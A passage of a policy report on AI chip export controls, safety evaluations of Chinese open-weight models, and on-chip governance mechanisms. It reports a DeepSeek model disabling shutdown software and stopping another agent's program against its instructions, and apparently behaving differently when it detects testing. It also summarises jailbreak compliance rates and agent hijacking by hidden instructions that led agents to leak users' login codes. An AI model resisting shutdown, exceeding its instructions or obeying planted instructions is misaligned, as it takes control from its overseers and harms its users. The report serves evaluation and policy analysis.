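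Gomes's evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, but that shows demand for chips, not that people switched models. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees were breaking their employers' rules rather than export law, and some of the banned tools were probably American. Gomes also cites the two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but that number would probably have grown quickly without any restrictions.

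Chinese open-weight models are popular even where American models are freely available. In a joint report on their use in the United States, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) attributes their spread to low cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. The Zeppelin captains likewise had reasons unrelated to American law for preferring hydrogen.

The main reply to Gomes is that restriction also keeps strong capabilities away from dangerous users. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Anyone can remove its safeguards and run copies privately. While the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, defenders can use them to find and fix vulnerable software before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's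 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, which suggests roughly how long defenders might have.

Gomes answers that closed models are vulnerable too. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to undo a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen such requests or withdraw the service, while the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

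Gomes and UK AISI are mostly concerned with different users. An ordinary user who loses a well-protected model may end up with a poorly protected one. A criminal can download the open-weight model whether or not the American one is on sale, so withholding the American model denies him only its extra ability. If the American model's safeguards work, they already deny him most of that ability. Withholding the model therefore adds protection mainly where the safeguards fail, but leaves every ordinary user who switches to a weaker substitute worse off.

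### DeepSeek's results in 2025

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the comparison. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

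One set of tests measured how often the models complied with openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that these included requests for help with phishing and malware. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

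Another set of tests concerned agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

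According to Ticong, R1 tried to send the attacker the user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models. This kind of hijacking is the closest match to a hydrogen fire, because it harms people who are using the technology as intended.

### Newer tests of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek

Moonshot's Kimi models have had less testing of this kind. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking late in 2025, it published results on ability, political censorship and downloads, but not on how often the model complied with harmful requests or was hijacked.

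CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI put it through four relevant tests:

- **Public hijacking attacks:** CAISI tried 31 known attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded.
- **Custom hijacking attacks:** An automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.
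- **Malicious cyber requests:** CAISI asked for help with 30 plainly malicious tasks, both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way.
- **Exploit development:** CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It refused none.

The last two results probably differ because CAISI's malicious requests stated a harmful purpose and its exploit tasks did not. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so the high refusal rate offers less protection than it seems to. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

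SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Both groups found that GLM-5.2 would carry out offensive cyber work, but they differ on how often it refuses biology requests, possibly because they asked different questions.

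The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or other offensive operations. The institutes measured its cyber ability with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and with a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

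| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

These results support the case for keeping the strongest models from dangerous users. The testers switched off the American services' extra safeguards, so the right-hand column shows what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. In July 2026 that attacker would have gained far more from an American model than from Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 could already break into a small, badly defended network once given a way in. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

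The newest results come from Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members are from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the group's 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. The model did better than earlier V4 versions on tests involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut it down. But it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 per cent when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interference.

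Fangcun's work supports the American finding that DeepSeek's safeguards have gaps, but the published account includes no American model's score on the same tests. One instruction had a large effect, which suggests that a careful business could remove much of this particular danger itself. The model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

### What else could explain the gap

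CAISI's position as a tester is awkward because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the department would clearly have liked an unflattering result. However, CAISI also published GLM-5.2's good results. SaferAI and UK AISI, which had less reason to promote American products, reported similar weaknesses in how models refuse cyber tasks.

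The way CAISI ran the models probably matters more. It tested the American models as the public would use them, through their developers' online services, which add filters on top of the models' own training. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a company hosting the model for itself would by default. This is a fair comparison of two products, but it makes GLM-5.2 look worse than a comparison of the models alone would. Z.ai's own online service might have done better. However, the comparison overstates how safe GLM-5.2 is in the hands of users determined to do harm, who can remove its refusals altogether.

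American open-weight models also have serious weaknesses. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study by the American networking company Cisco, tested attacks on eight open-weight models, including ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Openness therefore explains part of the gap between Chinese and American products, but probably not all of it, since the American group in CAISI's 2025 study included gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

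Tests that grade only final answers can hide some of the gap by counting unsafe responses as successes. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared leading open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 and found that an open model could refuse a request in its final answer while including the forbidden material in its visible reasoning. Ubicloud used Opus 4.8 to help run and write the study, so the baseline model helped judge its competitors.

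The models also differ in size and age. Cisco's eight ranged from a Google model with one billion parameters to others with tens of billions or more. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so testers cannot match them with open models of the same size. In CAISI's 2025 comparison, GPT-5 was about ten weeks newer than R1-0528, which is long enough for a developer to add defences against published attacks.

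Another possible explanation is developers' priorities. Z.ai and DeepSeek both work under American chip controls, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks that had worked on many open models. Ticong also mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Huawei says the model blocks nearly all common threats. If so, a company under some of the tightest American restrictions added safeguards that DeepSeek had left out, so a chip shortage cannot have made them impossible.

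Chinese regulation may have shaped those priorities. China requires public AI services to follow strict rules on political content, and CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, against 7 per cent in English. One would expect that pattern if developers put effort into what domestic regulators check. They may have cared less about the safeguards CAISI measured in 2025, against phishing and hijacked agents.

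No published study isolates the effect of export controls from these other causes. Every Chinese model in these tests comes from a developer that has worked under the chip controls, so the tests offer no comparison with an unrestricted Chinese developer. DeepSeek's safeguards improved while the controls were in force, but they might have improved faster without the controls. To measure displacement, a researcher would need to know what the same users did before and after losing an American model, and how often each model then caused harm.

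### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government briefly created something close to the necessary experiment. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

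Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality when they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

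The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

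Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were accurate, the directive kept very little from a foreign attacker, who could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders whom UK AISI wants to have a head start. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a programmer with a harmless question can still get an answer from a safeguarded model. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks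 and computing power for testing.

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review. Anthropic restored access the next day. This resembled conditional supply, except that the American seller made the promises instead of foreign buyers. The promises also dealt directly with safety, unlike the conditions on H200 sales.

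The government could act this quickly only because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. That control helps a supplier correct a dangerous product, but it also gives customers a reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup. By its own count, Anthropic had withdrawn a product used by hundreds of millions of people, over a flaw that the government had described to it only verbally.

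### What users turned to

There appears to be no published evidence of what Fable 5's users did during the suspension. Their easiest replacement was another safeguarded American model, since Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 and its other models running and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available. The suspension was therefore a much weaker test of whether restrictions push users to non-American models than a ban on all American models would have been.

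Even detailed usage figures would be hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive, so the launch could have caused any rise in its use that month. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, too short a time for a large company to move its software to a model on its own servers. Many users would also have waited, because Anthropic had said from the start that it was working to restore access.

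Developers used Chinese models heavily later in the year, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Fangcun reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, in the week after its release on 17 October, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens. The June suspension may have persuaded some developers to stop depending on one American supplier, but DeepSeek's low prices are a simpler explanation for most of that demand.

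## Engineering tests of safety conditions built into chips

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled the computers that ran the model, but a company that sells a chip loses control of it on delivery unless it builds a means of control into the chip.

Proposals for building safety conditions into chips are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

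The mechanisms also address different dangers. A smuggler may move chips to a forbidden buyer, or a thief may copy a model's weights, the main part of its trained parameters. A developer may train a model that a law or treaty forbids, or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

| Mechanism | What it does | Danger it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Times the chip's replies to servers in known places | Smuggling | Prototype on Nvidia H100s |
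| Signed proof of state | Shows which firmware and settings the chip has | Theft of model weights | On sale in Nvidia chips |
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows the chip unless the supplier renews it | Smuggling, and other breaches the supplier finds out about | Circuit designs |
| Throttling | Slows AI work on command | Unsafe deployment | Simulation |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Checks the chip's work against rules that can change | Forbidden training runs, theft and unsafe deployment | Outline designs |

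### Checking where a chip is

A location check depends on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so:

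maximum distance in km = one-way delay in milliseconds × 200

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from an American policy institute, gives an example using real network delays. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. IAPS concludes that it is very unlikely to be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the delay would be 24.24 milliseconds, and the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. The longer delay would give officials a reason to investigate, but it would not prove the chip was in China, since a badly connected chip in Japan could be just as slow.

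The formula assumes that no connection is faster than ordinary fibre. A stricter version uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The Tokyo chip could then be up to 1,400 km from the landmark, a range that includes parts of China, so an honest buyer would fail the check. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS thought the stricter version might fail to clear properly located chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example.

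Accuracy therefore depends on having landmarks nearby. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for methods of this kind. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) tested a similar system on internet addresses rather than AI chips, and reports locating them to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. That is enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai, but may not be enough to tell Gdansk in Poland from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. A well-funded buyer could also distort the timing, so IAPS recommends a register of where each chip is supposed to be.

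By either of two estimates, the checks would cost little for a company that sells millions of chips. IAPS expects a few dozen landmark servers to be enough, at $2,000 to $6,500 a year each to run, so 50 would cost at most $325,000 a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a much higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. Even the low end of that range would cover about 385 servers at IAPS's highest running cost.

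A basic location check has already worked on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia has developed optional software that works out which country a chip is in from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. TechInformed reports that the software will come first to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory.

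The check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it misses chips that disappear from a ship or a warehouse. It could still have exposed one alleged scheme that used non-working replica servers, because a replica could not have signed a landmark's number. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used replicas with copied labels to deceive inspectors.

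A location check enforces an export rule but does not make any AI model safer. A developer in Tokyo could pass every check while training a model that helps people build weapons. Careful safety testing would not prevent a developer in Shanghai from failing.

### Telling one chip from another

Location checks fail if someone copies a chip's secret key, because a decoy in Tokyo could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed. The order differs between chips and also depends on a starting number the server chooses, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

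Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. Comparing one new run with earlier recordings identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two runs identified it every time, but the test was so small that the true rate could be as low as 98.5 per cent. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would see 150 mistakes in each round of checks. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to tell larger numbers of chips apart.

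Timing is a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, roughly 300 times as long as a signal takes to travel from Tokyo to Osaka and back. If the running time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the estimate of the chip's distance would vary by 2,900 km. To keep the error below 100 km, the server would have to predict the running time to within a millisecond. Tee and Happel recognise this difficulty, but they report results only on how well the fingerprints identify chips. They also have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after shipping, in a hotter room or over years of use.

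### Proving what state a chip is in

A chip that can sign a reply to a landmark can also sign a description of itself. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, has a valid signature. It can then measure its firmware and settings, sign the measurements and send them to a remote service that compares them with the expected values. Engineers call this remote attestation.

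Attestation helps prevent model theft when the chip also has a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. A developer can encrypt its model before sending it abroad and release the key only to a chip that passes the check. The company hosting the model can then run it but can't easily copy it. Theft matters for safety as well as profit, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

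The same method could support a safety condition directly. Ansari says a chip could sign a statement that a particular safety test ran on a particular model and gave a particular result, without showing the model to the regulator. The signature would prove that the test took place, but people would still have to judge whether it was a good test. Ansari rates this use as needing research, partly because the protected areas on AI chips did not cover jobs spread across several chips as of April 2026. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated the protected areas of earlier processors.

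Chip owners can already get some of this through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program that reports each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults to a free Nvidia service. On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the service also runs a signed integrity check every day or on request. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, which gets the monitoring but not the signed check. The chips the United States has licensed for China therefore lack the feature that would be most useful for enforcing conditions on them.

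Fleet Intelligence would be a weak tool for enforcing safety terms. Owners can decline to install it. It shows how busy a chip is, but not which model the chip is running or whether anyone has tested that model. Nvidia does not mention a timed location check in its description of the product, so that feature may be separate or unfinished. The software cannot change a chip's settings, and Nvidia said when announcing it that its chips contain no kill switches.

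### Licences that expire

The cabinet's 1937 plan relied on airships' need for regular top-ups of helium. An expiring licence would make a durable chip depend on its supplier in a similar way, because permission to use the chip would run out:

1. The chip keeps a count of how much more work it may do, and reduces it with every calculation.
2. Before the count reaches zero, the chip sends a fresh random number to the licensing authority.
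3. If the authority is satisfied that the buyer has kept the terms, it signs the number and returns it with a new allowance.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to its count. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip stops or slows down.

Ansari summarises two designs. In James Petrie's, thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to resist attack. In the other design, from RAND, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock by licence, but Ansari judges that a version secure enough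 for export rules still needs research.

The licence would give a supplier a stronger hold over the buyer than helium did. LZ 130 could still fly on hydrogen, but a locked chip couldn't run without its licence, and the buyer would lose equipment it had already paid for. However, a licence doesn't detect a breach, so the supplier still needs a location check, an inspector or some other source of information to know when to refuse renewal.

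The length of the licence determines how soon a refusal to renew takes effect. A buyer with a 30-day licence could break the terms the day after renewal and keep using the chips for another 29 days. A one-day licence would cut that to at most a day, but a one-day outage of the licensing service could then stop every chip that depended on it. Chips on a 30-day licence renewed a week early could keep running through a week-long outage.

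Faults in the licensing circuits would also make chips less reliable. Petrie's design uses many blocks so that an attacker cannot disable the control in one place, but each block can also break. If, hypothetically, each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of shutting down by mistake, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year from this alone. For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that assumed rate, the licensing circuits would more than triple the number of replacements, and a single failed chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands.

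The loss of trust could be even more damaging. A government that can refuse to renew a chip's licence because of unsafe conduct can also refuse during a trade dispute. Ickes could block a delivery of helium only once the Germans had asked for it, but a licensing authority could disable equipment years after the sale. If a buyer expects a chip to last five years but sees a 10 per cent chance at the start of each year that politics will end its licence, the buyer can expect an average of only about 3.7 years of use, and would pay less or buy from Huawei. TechInformed reports that China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20.

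Several governments could share the power to renew, so that no single one could cut off a buyer. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. It would reassure buyers, but it would also let a buyer's allies protect it after a real breach.

### Slowing a chip on command

American export rules led Nvidia to make permanently slower chips for China. Throttling would instead let a chip run at full speed until someone had a reason to slow it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues designed controls for this and tested them in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100 (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026).

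The controls act on the chip's memory system rather than its calculating circuits. Reading a prompt reuses a lot of data, so it benefits from a large cache, a store of recently used data on the chip. Writing an answer involves little calculation for each item of data fetched, so it slows down when each fetch takes longer.

| Control, at its strongest setting | Slowdown in reading the prompt | Slowdown in writing the answer | Extra one-bit storage cells |
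|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cache to an eighth | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Make the cache take eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cut the cache's output rate to an eighth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Cut access to the cores' local memory to an eighth | 63% | 17% | None |

Slowing a whole conversation therefore takes at least two controls. The extra circuits are tiny compared with a modern chip, and the controls take effect almost immediately. The cut in cache size took the longest to settle, at about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. Ma, Forzani and colleagues also simulated six programs unrelated to language models. The memory controls mostly slowed these much less, although the cut in local memory severely slowed one scientific simulation. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything.

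These are good results for an inexpensive mechanism, but they come from a simulation of a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Ma, Forzani and colleagues expect newer chips to behave similarly because they have the same kinds of memory. Their tests covered running models but not training them, so the results don't show how well throttling would stop a forbidden training run.

Throttling is meant mainly for a model that has begun to act dangerously. Cutting a chip's speed by 80 per cent makes an hour's work take five hours, which gives people more time to respond. It doesn't make the model's actions less harmful, and an operator could recover the lost speed by using five times as many chips. Ma, Forzani and colleagues treat detecting when to slow the chip as a separate problem. They suggest either a signed command from a trusted authority or a detector on the chip, which would need advances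 in understanding how models work internally.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A forbidden training run is hard to recognise from a single chip. Suppose an agreement banned training with more than 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them could reach the limit in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Each chip would have done 10^21 operations, but it might do as many in 12 days of answering customers' questions, so a counter on each chip could not distinguish the training run from ordinary use.

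Analysing activity across a whole data centre works better. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise what they were doing.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the second processor. This processor could add up the work of linked chips without counting any twice, sign records of what they did and block work that broke a rule. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

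This mechanism comes closest of the five to a safety condition on the technology itself. A rule could allow the chip to run only models with a signed record of passing agreed tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a strong guarantee that the chip enforces its rules would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was. But the processor could enforce only conditions that engineers can define precisely, so it could confirm that a model had passed a test but not that the model was safe.

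FlexHEGs are also far from ready. Ansari rates them as needing research and found no published figure for how much they would slow a chip by passing all its data through a second processor. Their designers accept that early versions might have to compromise on security.

Buyers would also need to trust the guarantee processor, which could shut down their equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival countries could design it together and publish the design. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own, and the chip would run only while the two processors agreed. For illustration, the paper supposes that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

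Someone would also have to make sure that factories built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000 and examining it closely. If an attacker slipped n altered devices into production, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n:

- 5,000 altered devices: 99 per cent
- 1,000 altered devices: 63 per cent
- 100 altered devices: 10 per cent
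- 1 altered device: 0.1 per cent

A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, so inspectors would probably catch the preparations for one. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a model might take only a single altered device. Inspections would therefore be much better at preventing forbidden training than at preventing theft.

### Chips without these features

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips. Even if they started now, they would not finish before 2032. A firmware update could add location checks to some existing chips sooner, but not a guarantee processor. Huawei's chips would be outside the system unless China agreed to join it.

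Older chips would remain useful during that time, and some would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Small sites can also train models together. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether that approach can keep up with the largest models.

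## How governments, chipmakers and buyers have responded to conditions on chip sales

Most chips that could enforce a safety condition exist only as designs, but American officials have attached other conditions to chip sales since 2025. Buyers' reactions to those conditions are the best evidence so far of what they will accept. Officials have mostly used their leverage to ask for security and money.

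### The terms the United States has set

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had the most detailed conditions. BIS presented it as a way to build "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". A company that wanted to install American chips in foreign data centres could apply to become a "validated end user", so that it would not need a separate licence for each shipment.

*Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, required applicants to show either a good record of physical, cyber and personnel security at large data centres or a credible plan to achieve it. They also had to obey American export law, respect human rights and have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that the law restricts.

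Most of these terms concern security, but some would also have improved safety by making models harder to steal. The human rights term dealt with buyers' conduct, though a credible plan was enough to satisfy it.

Operators had until January 2026 to meet the baseline security requirements, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. The Trump administration had dropped the rule by then, so nobody found out how well operators would comply. The standards were still in the regulations in August 2026.

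In May 2025 the administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a much larger concession in July 2026, when the department let the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips without licences.

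In return, the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American computing infrastructure. BIS also cited the country's efforts to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to forbidden buyers, and its support for American military operations. It announced no condition on how the buyers would develop or test AI. By dropping the licences, the department gave up its chance to review the terms before each shipment.

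To sell H200s to China, the seller must show that the order will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must check the chip's performance and security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that remote access must have safeguards. Eligible chips can have a performance score just under 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit.

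President Trump had announced that the American government would allow these sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports, and Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that the government would presumably charge a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they entered the United States for the laboratory test. The test therefore lets the government collect its fee as well as check the chips.

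| Arrangement | Safety terms | Security terms | Revenue and trade terms | Record of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre standards, 2025 | Respect for human rights | Guarded sites, vetted staff, no restricted military ties | None | None, because officials did not enforce the rule |
| Licence-free chips for the Emirates, 2026 | None announced | Preventing diversion | Matching investment in the United States | Little public information |
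| H200 sales to China, 2026 | None | Customer screening, remote-access safeguards, laboratory test | 25 per cent for the government; protected supply for American customers | Few deliveries to check |

The revenue terms make the other conditions more expensive for the United States to enforce. Cutting off Germany's helium would have cost the United States about $45,000 a year in lost profit. Stopping H200 sales would cost the government $250 million for every $1 billion in lost sales, so a buyer has more reason to doubt that it would act on a breach.

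Enforcement of older rules has been slow. According to BIS, the American company Applied Materials sent chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese buyer through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment, it agreed to pay $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Bosch, which reported its own sales to Huawei, paid half their value. Both companies broke outright restrictions rather than conditions. A breach of conditions inside a buyer's data centre should be harder to detect than a shipment to a forbidden buyer.

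### The conditions Nvidia now sets

Some newer conditions come from the seller. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds, which buy AI chips and rent out access to them, must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it will allocate chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. It can set these terms because its customers want more chips than it can make.

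On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software, to verify where their chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, by Epoch AI's count. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says Nvidia gave no start date. The article also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best.

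One reseller's reaction suggests that buyers with no good alternative will accept such conditions. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia. Since November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, although Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for many sales to American-owned companies. Rudometkin told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

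Nvidia made its announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

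### The Chip Security Act

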